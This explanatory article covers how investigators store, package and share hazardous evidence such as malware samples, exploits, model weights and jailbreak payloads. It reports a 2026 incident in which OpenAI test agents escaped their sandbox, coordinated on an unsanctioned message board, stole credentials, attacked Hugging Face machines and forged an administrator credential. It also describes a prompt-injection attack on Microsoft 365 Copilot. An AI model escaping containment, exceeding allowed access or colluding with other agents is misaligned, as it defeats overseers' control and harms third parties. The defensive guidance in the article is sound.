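# Secure handling of malware, exploits, model weights and jailbreak payloads in incident investigations

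## Dangerous evidence and the people who handle it

When an organisation suffers a computer intrusion, or an AI system does something its developer never intended, investigators gather evidence to reconstruct what happened. Most of that evidence is inert, such as log entries, emails and sign-in records. Hazardous artifacts are the pieces of evidence that can do harm if the wrong person or system runs, copies or reads them. The main kinds are malware, exploit code, the weights of an AI model, and jailbreak payloads, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. Investigators often need these artifacts to do their work, but cannot email them to each other as they would a spreadsheet.

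A 2026 incident produced several kinds of dangerous evidence at once. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model with software tools that let it run commands and act on other systems.) According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. From 8 July they exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and reached the internet. They found Hugging Face passwords and access tokens that users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.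 In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside study for which OpenAI gave access to its premises, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test, according to the Hugging Face account in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

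### What sets off the harm

Malware is the oldest of the four kinds of evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) defines it as a program hidden inside another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise compromise the victim's system. A captured copy that analysts keep for study is called a sample. A sample does harm only when it runs. The obvious danger is a careless double-click, but a file can also start code without anyone clicking on it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines when ordinary processing software handled it.

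Exploit code takes advantage of a flaw in somebody else's software. A proof of concept is a version that shows the flaw can be exploited. An exploit lets an attacker into a system only if the flaw hasn't been fixed there, so it becomes less dangerous as people install the fix. The danger can stay high for some time after the flaw becomes public. OpenAI reported that on 19 July 2026, agents fetched an exploit for a recent, already public flaw in Linux, adapted it to the machine they were running on and took full control of that machine.

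Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. A thief can run it without the developer's safeguard classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and the developer can't disable the stolen copy with a patch. Some weights don't pose this risk because their developers publish them for anyone to download. After the attack, OpenAI moved the saved versions of its internal research model into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protected them.

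A model only has to read a jailbreak payload to be affected by it, though the same text is harmless to a person. Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will come across while doing something else. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a case in which testers used instructions in an email to extract a user's sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The attack could work without the user's knowledge. Investigators increasingly use AI models to read evidence, so such text can affect the tools they use to examine it.

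Agent transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs during one run, can carry both exploit code and jailbreak payloads. They include any working exploit the agent wrote and any hostile text it read. A victim's attack logs can contain the same kinds of material. Hugging Face held a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, and its staff first tried to analyse it with AI models that other companies host. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit payloads. Hugging Face then analysed the log on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public.

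### Three risks, and how they pull against each other

Anyone who handles a hazardous artifact has to prevent a person or an automatic process from accidentally activating it, keep it from people who would misuse it, and preserve its value as evidence. Security staff in a hurry are most likely to forget the last of these. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe that value as the ability of findings to survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. An investigator who cannot show where a file came from, or that nobody has altered it, may be unable to prove what they learned from it.

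Deleting a dangerous file removes the risk that it will be activated or leaked, but also destroys evidence. OpenAI faced this choice in July, after its agents had used an account on an outside storage service to store stolen credentials and attack files, some of which were publicly accessible. OpenAI's responders preserved the files before removing them from public view, then found Hugging Face credentials among them. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, which suggested that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation had also found the storage account, so the link might well have emerged anyway, but deleting the files would have destroyed one of the clues.

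Leaving dangerous material where it is can be worse. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and forging code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the Artifactory server. They used it to make themselves a new, working administrator credential. In such a case, a responder wants to quarantine the artifact, keeping it intact but allowing only named people to use it for a stated purpose.

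Older guidance describes less obvious conflicts. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that if an infected computer is disconnected to contain malware, some malware may respond by overwriting the hard drive. Backups protect evidence against corruption, but each one is another copy to guard. Guttman, White and Walraven (2022), in *Digital Evidence Preservation*, NIST's advice to police evidence units, judge it generally infeasible to remove selected material from a copied disk, so an evidence copy of an infected disk also contains the malware.

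### The basic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. If an investigator computes a hash at collection and stores it where nobody handling the file can alter it, they can later show that the file has not changed. Guttman and colleagues recommend hashing as close to the moment of collection as possible, because a hash cannot be used to detect changes made before it was computed. Two organisations can also compare hashes to find out whether they hold the same malware, without either of them sending it. Hashes are a form of derived information, as are indicators, descriptions and summaries, which give information about an artifact without containing it.

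Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Guttman and colleagues call it the strongest protection against disclosure of stored evidence, whether by an insider or an intruder. It also stops a careless click from running a sample. But the key effectively becomes part of the evidence, because a file that nobody can decrypt five years later is useless.

Analysts usually have to run a sample to see what it does, and they should do so in an isolated environment. Souppaya and Scarfone prefer that the analyst take the sample from the infected machine and put it on a separate test system, often a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). The malware infects the simulated computer while the analyst watches from the clean one outside, then discards the infected copy and loads a fresh one. Examining the stored files without running anything is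 safer but can be much slower. Some malware also detects that it is inside a virtual machine and changes its behaviour. Any connection allowed out of the isolated environment can also provide a way to escape. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got out through the one server they were allowed to use.

Chain of custody is the record of what was done with a piece of evidence. As defined in NIST's *chain of custody* entry, it covers each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of collection or transfer, and the purpose of each transfer. The record mainly guards ordinary evidence against tampering, but for a hazardous artifact it also lists everyone from whom the artifact could have leaked.

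### Who handles the evidence

The victim usually finds the first artifacts, on its own machines, and wants to know how to get the attacker out. The developer or owner of the affected technology wants to fix it. An incident may involve more than one developer or owner. In the July attack, OpenAI owned the models, and JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had to reproduce the flaws the agents had found before it could check its patches. Technical investigators analyse the artifacts. They may be employees or hired specialists such as CrowdStrike, the security firm OpenAI engaged. An assessor is an outside person or body that examines an organisation's systems or incidents and reaches its own view. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had that role at OpenAI.

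The official who carries out a compliance review judges whether an organisation met its legal or contractual duties. This job differs from analysis and may not require the artifact. US defence procurement rules, for example, prohibit contractors from sending malware to the contracting officer. The handling channel is the route, staff and equipment through which the artifact travels and can be examined. People disagree about whether the compliance official belongs in that channel.

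In an AI case, what each of these people can find out depends heavily on their level of access to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three:

- **White-box access** includes the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. Typically only the developer has it.
- **Grey-box access** covers the system in use, meaning its logs, instructions, stored documents and records of tool use, without the weights or training data. This is the usual position of a company that has deployed somebody else's model.
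- **Black-box access** is limited to what goes in and what comes out. An outside regulator often starts here.

They illustrate the difference with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can test whether someone poisoned the training data. The firm can search its logs for a planted instruction and replay the parts of the system it controls. The regulator sees only the bad advice and has to infer the cause, perhaps by experimenting on a substitute model, so its conclusions deserve less confidence. They acknowledge that real access doesn't always fit these three levels, since an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the developer's instructions to the model. Still, in AI cases the access that supports the firmest conclusions also exposes the most dangerous material.

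### Three views of how far the artifact should travel

The first view is that the holder should package the artifact properly and send it to whoever is competent to analyse it. A victim's description may leave out a detail that a specialist would have recognised, and a specialist who sees samples from many victims can connect their cases. The second view is that the holder should share in tiers, giving the working exploit to those who must fix the flaw and derived information to everyone else. The third view is that the holder should keep the artifact and let the investigator examine it on the holder's premises or through a connection the holder controls.

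Much of the disagreement is about whether derived information is enough for the task at hand. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observed that Hugging Face's later technical account of the July attack contained specific lines of code, while OpenAI's contained none. For some purposes, a description is not enough. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

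Leaks also differ in whether anyone can repair them. Software owners can, at least in principle, patch the flaw behind a leaked exploit, but nobody can recall leaked weights. Before sending an artifact, its holder must therefore consider whether the recipient will guard it equally well, and small assessors may not. Keeping the artifact in place avoids that risk but lets the organisation under investigation control what the investigator sees. The remaining question is whether a compliance official can fairly judge an organisation's conduct without ever receiving the artifact that caused the damage.

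## The case for sending the sample: how malware is packaged and transferred

Organisations that find malware usually send the file to someone who can analyse it, mainly because a description contains only what its writer noticed. Antivirus companies ask customers for samples, several governments run websites that receive them, and US defence rules require contractors to submit the malware they isolate to a specialist Defense Department centre.

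In Ghetto Forensics' *Is Google Scanning Malware Email Attachments Between Researchers* (2014), the malware analyst Brian Baskin explains how he asks for help when he gets stuck. He sends another researcher the file, points to a position in it and asks what they make of that part. On the day he wrote, he was trying to decrypt a set of strings in a sample, so he couldn't have described what they contained.

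Laboratories need the file for both static analysis (reading the program's code without running it) and dynamic analysis (running it in isolation). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a laboratory that does both. According to CISA's *Malware Analysis*, its experts take apart worms, spyware and other malicious programs, then send back a technical document with advice on removing the malware and recovering from it. The victim's logs are a poor substitute because they show only what the program did on that victim's machines, and it may have functions that its operator never used there.

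A sample can also help people other than the victim who sent it, because malware authors reuse code and a laboratory can recognise it in other cases. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre built a malware repository, Azul, partly for this purpose. The centre says Azul groups related samples and helps analysts find variants of a malware family more efficiently. Hashes are little use for finding variants, since each variant has its own.

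CISA opened its automated analysis service to the public in April 2024. By then, nearly 400 users at government and military organisations had submitted more than 1,600 files. From these, CISA identified about 200 suspicious or malicious files and web addresses, roughly one for every eight files submitted, and quickly shared them with partners. The figures show that samples reach other defenders, but CISA did not report how many organisations used the warnings to stop an attack.

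Investigators can also link some attacks without having the file. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) describes a revised questionnaire in which organisations report what they saw in standard terms, so that CISA can compare the answers and warn other potential targets. The case for sending samples is strongest when someone needs to know how the malware works, what else it can do or how to remove it.

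### The archive with the password "infected"

If someone emails malware as an ordinary attachment, the recipient may open it by mistake, or antivirus software at either end or on a mail server in between may delete it. Malware researchers deal with both problems by putting the file in an encrypted ZIP archive with a password they all know.

Stevens (2016), in *Handling Malware Samples*, describes his own version of the method. He works through three steps:

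1. He adds ".vir" to the end of the file's name, so that "sample.exe" becomes "sample.exe.vir". Windows uses the ending to decide which program should open a file, and it has no program for ".vir". An accidental double-click therefore doesn't run the sample. He keeps the original ending in the name, so the next analyst can still see what kind of file it was.
2. He puts the sample in a ZIP archive of its own, with no other samples.
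3. He encrypts the archive with the password "infected".

Stevens didn't know where the password came from and asked his readers if they did. Some companies now come close to requiring it. In its *Sample submission guide*, the security company ESET asks customers always to use "infected" because its automated system can't unpack archives with other passwords. ESET also asks for only one file per email, unless the files are connected, such as a small program that downloads malware and the malware it downloads.

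The password used to encrypt the sample can be one that everyone knows, because it only has to prevent accidents and automatic interference. To run the sample, someone has to open the archive, type the password, extract the file and remove the extra ending, and it's hard to do all that without realising what the file is. Antivirus scanners look for patterns of bytes from known malware, and encryption scrambles those patterns. Cluley's *Why you shouldn’t Gmail ZIP files with a password of ‘infected’* says that an easily guessed password doesn't matter when the aim is to stop automated systems from looking inside.

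The password "infected" does not keep the sample secret, because anyone who intercepts the archive, receives it by mistake or finds it on a shared drive can try that password and open it. In *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers*, Zeltser also doubts how well it prevents accidents among specialists, who may type it without thinking. He prefers "malware" because he wants recipients to consider what they are about to extract, though it came a distant second to "infected" in his informal poll of researchers.

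### When the contents have to stay secret

ZIP programs offer an old encryption method, ZipCrypto, and a newer one based on AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Stevens chooses ZipCrypto because the programming language Python can read it without extra software. The weaker encryption is safer for him because his Python analysis tools can examine the sample without saving an unprotected copy to disk, which leaves fewer copies that someone could click on. He loses no secrecy, because his password is "infected" and anyone could open an AES archive with that password too.

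The difference between ZipCrypto and AES matters once the password is secret. A design flaw in ZipCrypto lets an attacker who knows a short stretch of the packed data work out the cipher's internal keys without guessing the password. Program files often contain predictable stretches. AES has no comparable known weakness, so an attacker has to guess the password, which is impractical if it is long and random.

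A standard ZIP archive also leaves the name and checksum of each file readable, as Zeltser points out. A checksum is a short number that programs use to detect damage. It is calculated from the original file, so it stays the same whatever password the sender chooses, and a scanner can use it to recognise known malware. A file name can reveal more, for instance if a responder has named the sample after the victim. The 7-Zip format can encrypt file names as well, but the sender has to turn that option on.

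Anyone who has a shared password can pass it on. Encrypting the file to a named recipient, for example with the program PGP, removes the need for one. The recipient creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. The sender still needs to check that the public key belongs to the right person. Cluley recalls that malware researchers used to protect their virus collections this way in transit.

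Some researchers think everyone should still use PGP. One commented on Baskin's post that ZIP encryption is insecure and easily broken, and that professional antivirus researchers always use PGP. Others replied that this is unrealistic for many victims. An employer may not provide or allow PGP, and an ordinary employee who has to retrieve a suspicious file from a machine the security team can't reach may only be able to make a ZIP archive.

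The choice of protection should depend on the sample. If the malware is common, a leak adds little to what criminals already have, and an archive with the usual password, "infected", is good enough. Encryption to a named recipient is worth the trouble when the file contains an exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed, it holds information about the victim, or the attacker doesn't yet know that anyone has found it. If the recipient has no PGP key, an AES-encrypted archive is a reasonable second choice, provided the password is long and sent through a separate channel.

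Another option is to secure the transfer itself. The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL) receives evidence over SFTP, an encrypted file-transfer system. Under the procedures in CIRCL's *TR-39*, a victim first reports the incident, then receives a username, the server's address and the fingerprint of the server's key. When connecting, the victim should proceed only if the server's fingerprint matches the one they received. The encryption protects the file in transit, and the fingerprint check shows that it is going to the right server. Neither protects the file once CIRCL has stored it, so the file still needs its own packaging.

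### Formats that software can read

A ZIP archive is convenient for a person who handles a few samples a week, but laboratories that process thousands need a format that their software can pack, label and open automatically.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security developed a file format called CaRT. According to CybercentreCanada's *CaRT (Compressed and RC4 Transport)* (2023), a CaRT file starts with a 38-byte header that identifies the format and has room for an encryption key. An optional block of information about the sample follows, then the sample itself, compressed and encrypted with RC4, an old cipher. The file ends with the sample's hashes, computed during packing, and a short block that lets a program find those hashes without reading everything before them.

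By default, CaRT stores the key in the header and always uses the same one, the first eight digits of pi written twice. Like the password "infected", this stops scanners from recognising the contents and people from running them by accident, but anyone with the right software can unpack them. *Crate cart_container*, the Docs.rs documentation for one CaRT library, describes the encryption as "intentionally weak and only intended for obfuscation". A sender can choose a private key instead, in which case the header contains zeros and the recipient must get the key another way. Even then, RC4's age makes it a poor choice for protecting real secrets.

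The hashes inside a CaRT file can reveal damage in transit, but if the file uses the default key, anyone could unpack it, change the sample and repack it with new hashes. The sender therefore still needs to send a copy of the hash separately.

CISA uses CaRT in Thorium, its open-source malware analysis platform. Pulsedive's *Thorium 101* explains that Thorium converts every uploaded file to CaRT, and notes that security software sometimes quarantines samples stored in ordinary ZIP archives or with changed file extensions. Analysts can download a sample as a CaRT file or an encrypted ZIP. CISA's *Downloading Files* describes ZIP as more user-friendly but recommends CaRT for large files and large numbers of files, because ZIP puts more load on the server.

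CaRT packages a single file. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a language for describing a whole attack in a form that different organisations' software can read, and the description can include a sample. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), published by the standards body OASIS, defines an Artifact object that carries either the file itself, encoded as text, or a link to it, but not both. A sender who uses a link must also supply a hash so that the recipient can check the download.

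Two optional fields for dangerous files record the encryption method and the decryption key. Keirstead (2017) quoted the proposal that led to them in an email to the OASIS group, *File/Artifact Encryption & Archive Properties*. The proposal was to support the exchange of "defanged" malware in password-encrypted archives. OASIS's example is a ZIP archive whose password, "My voice is my passport", is in the same record as the archive. This lets software unpack the sample automatically, but it also lets anyone who obtains the record unpack it. A sender who needs secrecy should leave the key field empty and send the key separately.

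The hashes in an Artifact object cover the bytes that it carries or links to, which for a packed sample means the archive. An analyst needs the hash of the program inside to tell whether two victims have the same malware, and the sender can supply that hash in a separate File object. OASIS also bars Artifact objects from using the usual STIX field for a record's creator, so the sender has to document elsewhere who collected the sample and who handed it over.

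MISP, a widely used platform for sharing threat information, has adopted the same approach. Its users create an entry for an incident and add the details they want to share. Its artifact template has the same two fields as STIX, for encryption method and key, and the description of the key field is identical. Anyone who can read a complete entry can therefore unpack the sample, so the entry's sharing settings matter more than the encryption. The template also labels MD5 as insecure, although many malware databases still use this older type of hash.

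### What happens when a laboratory receives it

CISA keeps malware separate from the report about it. Help Net Security explains that a victim first files an incident report and receives an ID number, then uploads the malicious file through a malware analysis form and uses the number to link the two. Staff can then read and compare incident reports that have no live malware attached.

CISA has offered automated analysis through Malware Next-Gen, which examines files with static and dynamic tools in a secure environment. It returns the results as a PDF for people and in STIX for software. As of March 2025, the terms in CISA's *Malware Next-Generation Analysis* limited accounts to US citizens. Anyone else could submit a sample anonymously but would not receive the results.

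When a case needs human analysis, CISA's analysts work on a standalone network with no connection to the agency's everyday business systems. A sample that escapes the machine it is running on should be able to reach only other laboratory machines. CISA also has a secure facility for classified work, where it can discuss a case with intelligence agencies, the police and trusted outsiders.

In return, registered users of Malware Next-Gen had to accept that they had no reasonable expectation of privacy in anything they sent, and that the government could disclose or use it for any lawful purpose. The benefit to the sender also varies by country. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security accepts suspicious files from the public but doesn't produce a report on them. A Canadian victim who submits a file helps the centre protect others, but has to look elsewhere for help with its own incident.

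### A worked example: from infected server to laboratory

Suppose a hospital finds an unfamiliar program called update.exe on one of its servers. The program has been contacting an unknown address at night. The antivirus software doesn't recognise it, and nothing suggests that the attacker knows it has been found.

The hospital's responder first disconnects the server from the network, because the program might spread to machines that hold patient records. Some malware wipes the disk when it loses its connection, but she judges that spreading is the worse risk. She copies update.exe to a clean drive and immediately computes its hash. She uses SHA-256, as Zeltser advises, because people can make two different files with the same MD5 hash. She also checks that the hospital's contracts allow her to give the file to an outsider, and asks the laboratory how to send it.

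Next she renames the file update.exe.vir. This doesn't affect the hash, which depends on the file's contents, not its name. The laboratory has no PGP key but accepts 7-Zip archives, so she puts the file in one and turns on the option that hides file names. She chooses a long random password instead of "infected", because the program may contain details of the hospital's network and she doesn't want the attacker to learn that she has the file. Then she computes a second hash, of the finished archive.

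She uploads the archive and both hashes through the laboratory's website. She then phones the laboratory on a number she already had, gives the password and reads out both hashes again. She avoids email because whoever broke into the server may also be reading the hospital's mail, and an attacker who saw both the archive and the password would know exactly what she had found.

The laboratory computes the archive's hash before opening it and compares it with the one the responder read out. If they differ, something damaged or altered the file in transit, and she has to send it again. If they match, an analyst moves the archive to an isolated machine, extracts the program and checks its hash too. A mismatch at that stage would mean the responder had packed the wrong file, or a version that had changed since she first copied it.

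Each of them writes down what they did. For this transfer, the chain of custody might look like this:

| Time | Who | Action and purpose | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Hospital responder | Copied update.exe from the server to preserve it | Recorded for the program |
| 09:40 | Hospital responder | Packed the program for transfer | Recorded for the archive |
| 10:05 | Hospital responder | Uploaded the archive for analysis | Read out by phone |
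| 10:20 | Laboratory intake officer | Received the archive | Archive matches |
| 10:45 | Laboratory analyst | Extracted the program to examine it | Program matches |

The analyst can now run the program. CISA advises Thorium's users to unpack samples only somewhere safe, such as a virtual machine behind a firewall. It also warns that they may have to turn off antivirus software there, since most antivirus programs quarantine known malware as soon as it appears. Isolation is then more important because the machine has lost its usual protection. The analyst also blocks the machine's internet access, since the program might otherwise contact its operator and reveal that somebody is studying it. An analyst who asks an AI model to help read the code should know that some malware contains text aimed at such models.

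### What goes wrong, and what can be done about it

Mail services have interfered with this method for years. On 14 February 2014, Baskin tried to send a colleague a sample through Gmail in the usual way, and Gmail blocked it as a virus. Gmail kept blocking it after he changed the password, eventually to one of 24 characters, so it briefly seemed that Google could break strong passwords.

Baskin then ran a more careful test. He packed the same piece of malware with each of 25 common passwords and with "infected", in both ZIP and 7-Zip formats, and attached all the archives to an email. Gmail detected malware only in the ZIP archive whose password was "infected". He had seen his earlier results because Gmail, once it had flagged an attachment, blocked anything with the same file name for about five minutes, even a text file full of spaces.

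A member of Google's antivirus team replied that an outside company's scanning software, which Gmail used, had been trying "infected" as a password and blocking malware researchers' mail as a result. He wrote that Google was working on turning the feature off. Another commenter suggested that antivirus products probably do this because their developers use the same products to examine incoming samples, many of which arrive in archives with that password.

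Switching to another password only partly solves this. Zeltser found that Google Drive also seemed to try "infected", and he recommends a less common password, but a company such as ESET can't process archives that use one. Some mail systems block every archive they can't scan, whatever its password. Download links can fail as well. The file-sharing site Mediafire suspended public access to the account of Contagio, a malware research blog, after Google's Safe Browsing service reported harmful files there. As a last resort, Zeltser suggests sending a USB stick by post. These failures delay the sample without putting anyone at risk, and a laboratory with its own upload page avoids most of them.

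Victim data inside the sample is a harder problem. Malware built for one target may contain the names of internal servers or passwords the attacker has already stolen. If the malware is hidden in a document, the whole document goes to the laboratory with it. CISA asks people filling in its incident form to include personal information only when necessary to understand the incident. A writer can leave such information out of a report, but cutting it out of a sample changes the sample's hash and may change how it behaves, so the laboratory would no longer be examining what the attacker used.

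Encrypting the file for a named recipient keeps the victim's information from everyone except the laboratory. The laboratory's rules govern what happens after that, and terms as broad as Malware Next-Gen's give the victim little say. A hospital could ask for a written agreement on who may see the file and when the laboratory will delete it. If the laboratory refuses, the hospital may reasonably send only hashes and a description and accept a less complete analysis.

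Public scanning sites carry a different risk. VirusTotal, the best known, checks an uploaded file with many antivirus products and returns results within minutes. Zeltser warns that uploading a sample to such a site also gives other people access to it. One of them could be the attacker, who can search the site for the malware's hash without downloading anything. If the attacker made the malware for a single victim, a match means that the victim, or someone helping the victim, has found it. The attacker can then delete their traces or switch to tools that nobody has seen yet.

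It is safer to search for the hash first and keep the file private. Under CIRCL's procedures, responders compute the file's MD5 hash, look it up on VirusTotal, and then upload the sample to CIRCL's own analysis service, so VirusTotal never receives the file. If the malware is widespread, the responder may find what she needs in existing reports without sending the sample to anyone. For a program made to attack one hospital, the search will probably find nothing, and she will need a laboratory she trusts to keep the file private.

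## The case for sharing in tiers: exploit code for the fixer, a description for others

Suppose the laboratory finds that the hospital's mysterious program got in through a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer server that thousands of other organisations also run. The sample contains a working exploit for that flaw. The company that makes the server needs the exploit to find the faulty code and show that its fix works. The other organisations need to know that they are exposed, how to spot an attack and what to do until the fix arrives. The laboratory can tell them all of this without sending the exploit, which somebody would probably leak if thousands of organisations had it.

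The main argument for sharing in tiers is that each further copy of an exploit adds about as much risk as the first but usually much less benefit. The first copy does a great deal of good if it goes to the company that can fix the flaw, because the fix protects every customer who installs it. The CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, describes the aim as helping defenders to act without increasing the attackers' advantage. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until nobody is left, and sharing in tiers adds the question of how much to tell each of them.

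### From a working exploit to a public warning

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way to share a flaw in tiers. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor prepares a fix, and both then tell the public. One international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and another, ISO/IEC 30111, covers what the vendor does in between. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts ISO/IEC 30111, adding phases to match what CERT/CC staff have seen in practice.

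The most recent official guidance is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. TechInformed notes that it creates no new legal requirement.

The laboratory first has to get the exploit to the vendor safely. CERT/CC's *Create Secure Channels for Reporting* recommends a web form with an encrypted connection, and advises against building a new process around PGP, the encryption program that some malware researchers still insist on. Vendors' security teams often share a single PGP key, and someone decrypts the message and pastes it as plain text into the team's case-tracking system. PGP then protects the report only in transit, which the web form would also do. It is also easy to make serious mistakes with PGP, such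 as sending someone the private key. But if a web form emails the sender a copy of the report as confirmation, the details of the flaw travel unencrypted.

The report should contain what CISA calls a minimized proof of concept, with a written explanation and an impact assessment. In the hospital's case, the laboratory would remove the attacker's code for stealing passwords and spreading through the network. It would keep only the part that triggers the flaw and make it do something harmless, such as opening the calculator. The vendor can then see that an outsider can run commands on its server, and anyone who steals the report gets less than the attacker had.

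A description alone may not get the vendor's or the coordinator's attention. Because its staff is limited, CERT/CC gives low priority to reports that have neither a proof of concept nor a proposed patch, and may decline them. In July 2026, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that AI-scale disclosure was also overwhelming software maintainers. A working proof of concept is one of the quicker ways to tell a real flaw from an imagined one.

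Next, the vendor tries to reproduce the flaw. CERT/CC treats a report as credible if the vendor or a third-party analyst confirms it. Without either confirmation, it weighs other signs, including whether the report is detailed enough for someone to reproduce the flaw. CISA can also act as a go-between. According to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), CISA's analysts check whether the flaw is already known, put the researcher in touch with the vendor and ask the vendor to validate the claim. A specialist laboratory assesses the technical impact if necessary.

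The vendor can test a fix by running the proof of concept again. If the calculator still opens on the repaired server, the fix has failed. CISA recommends that the vendor give details of the fix to the researcher, who can check it independently, and look for other flaws of the same kind. The vendor could not do this work nearly as well from a summary.

### How long to keep the flaw quiet

Everyone who knows about the flaw normally keeps quiet until the fix is ready, a period called the embargo. CERT/CC aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, though it will negotiate. It may publish sooner if it has significant evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. The hospital's laboratory has such evidence, so the vendor should not expect the full 45 days.

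CISA warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently. An embargo with many participants is also more likely to leak, perhaps by accident. That is a good reason to keep the top tier small, but some flaws make this difficult. If the file-transfer server contains a software library that 50 other companies also use, all 50 have something to fix. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, publishes separate guidelines for such cases, and CISA refers vendors to them.

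A researcher may also hesitate to give an exploit to a government that could use it for spying. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that flaws reported through its disclosure programme do not go through that process. This should reassure researchers, but the rule covers what officials do with the flaw, and researchers cannot check who has seen the exploit.

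When the embargo ends, the vendor publishes an advisory. CISA wants it to cover:

- the affected products and versions
- the root cause and severity of the flaw
- whether attackers are using it, and how to recognise an attack
- the fix, and any temporary protection.

None of this requires the exploit itself. CERT/CC gives similar advice to researchers who publish on their own after a vendor ignores them. It recommends explaining enough for users to understand the problem and protect themselves, and leaving out a full proof of concept that others could misuse.

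An advisory still helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out the flaw. Withholding the exploit gives customers extra time to install the fix, perhaps only a few days if the flaw is easy to find. Even so, CISA advises vendors against fixing flaws without telling anyone, and cites CERT/CC's observation that customers are far less likely to install such fixes.

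### Labels that limit who passes information on

Someone who receives a description also needs to know whether they can pass it on. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains. The sender puts one of its labels on a document or message. The encyclopedia entry *System for classifying sensitive information* summarises the current version, which FIRST released in August 2022. The labels work as follows:

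| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the named recipients, such as the people in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The laboratory might mark the exploit TLP:RED and send it to two engineers at the server's manufacturer. It could send the attacker's network addresses as TLP:AMBER to a company that monitors hospitals' computer networks, which could then warn its clients. TLP:AMBER+STRICT would be too restrictive here, because the company could protect its own machines but could not warn the hospitals. The eventual advisory would be marked TLP:CLEAR.

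TLP works only if recipients respect the labels. A label doesn't encrypt anything, and it doesn't show that the recipient can store an exploit safely. It also sets few limits on what a permitted recipient may do with the information, so a sender who wants to restrict its use needs a contract.

### What a good description contains

US-CERT's *Malware Initial Findings Report* (2017) shows how much a laboratory can tell people without giving them the malware. US-CERT was the US government team whose work CISA later took over. The report describes a program, now usually known as NotPetya, that spread around the world in June 2017. It is marked TLP:WHITE, the old name for TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could read it within days of the outbreak.

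The report identifies two files and gives the size, several hashes and the antivirus products' names for each. Two dozen products detected the main file, under names as different as Petya, GoldenEye and Diskcoder, so a hospital that searched its antivirus records for only one of these names might have missed the infection.

US-CERT then describes what the malware does. The agency concluded that it was in effect a data wiper, though it looks like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands money to restore them. The malware tries for an hour to break into other machines on the network, partly with stolen passwords and partly with EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. Then it restarts the computer, scrambles the index that the computer uses to find its files and demands $300. The analysts found no connection between the key that scrambles the index and the identification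 number shown to the victim, so the attacker couldn't work out the key from the number. US-CERT advised victims not to pay.

A victim with no malware analyst could act on that advice immediately. The report also contains short byte patterns that a network administrator could search for to see whether the malware was spreading. For most organisations in June 2017, this was more useful than the sample.

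### What a description leaves out

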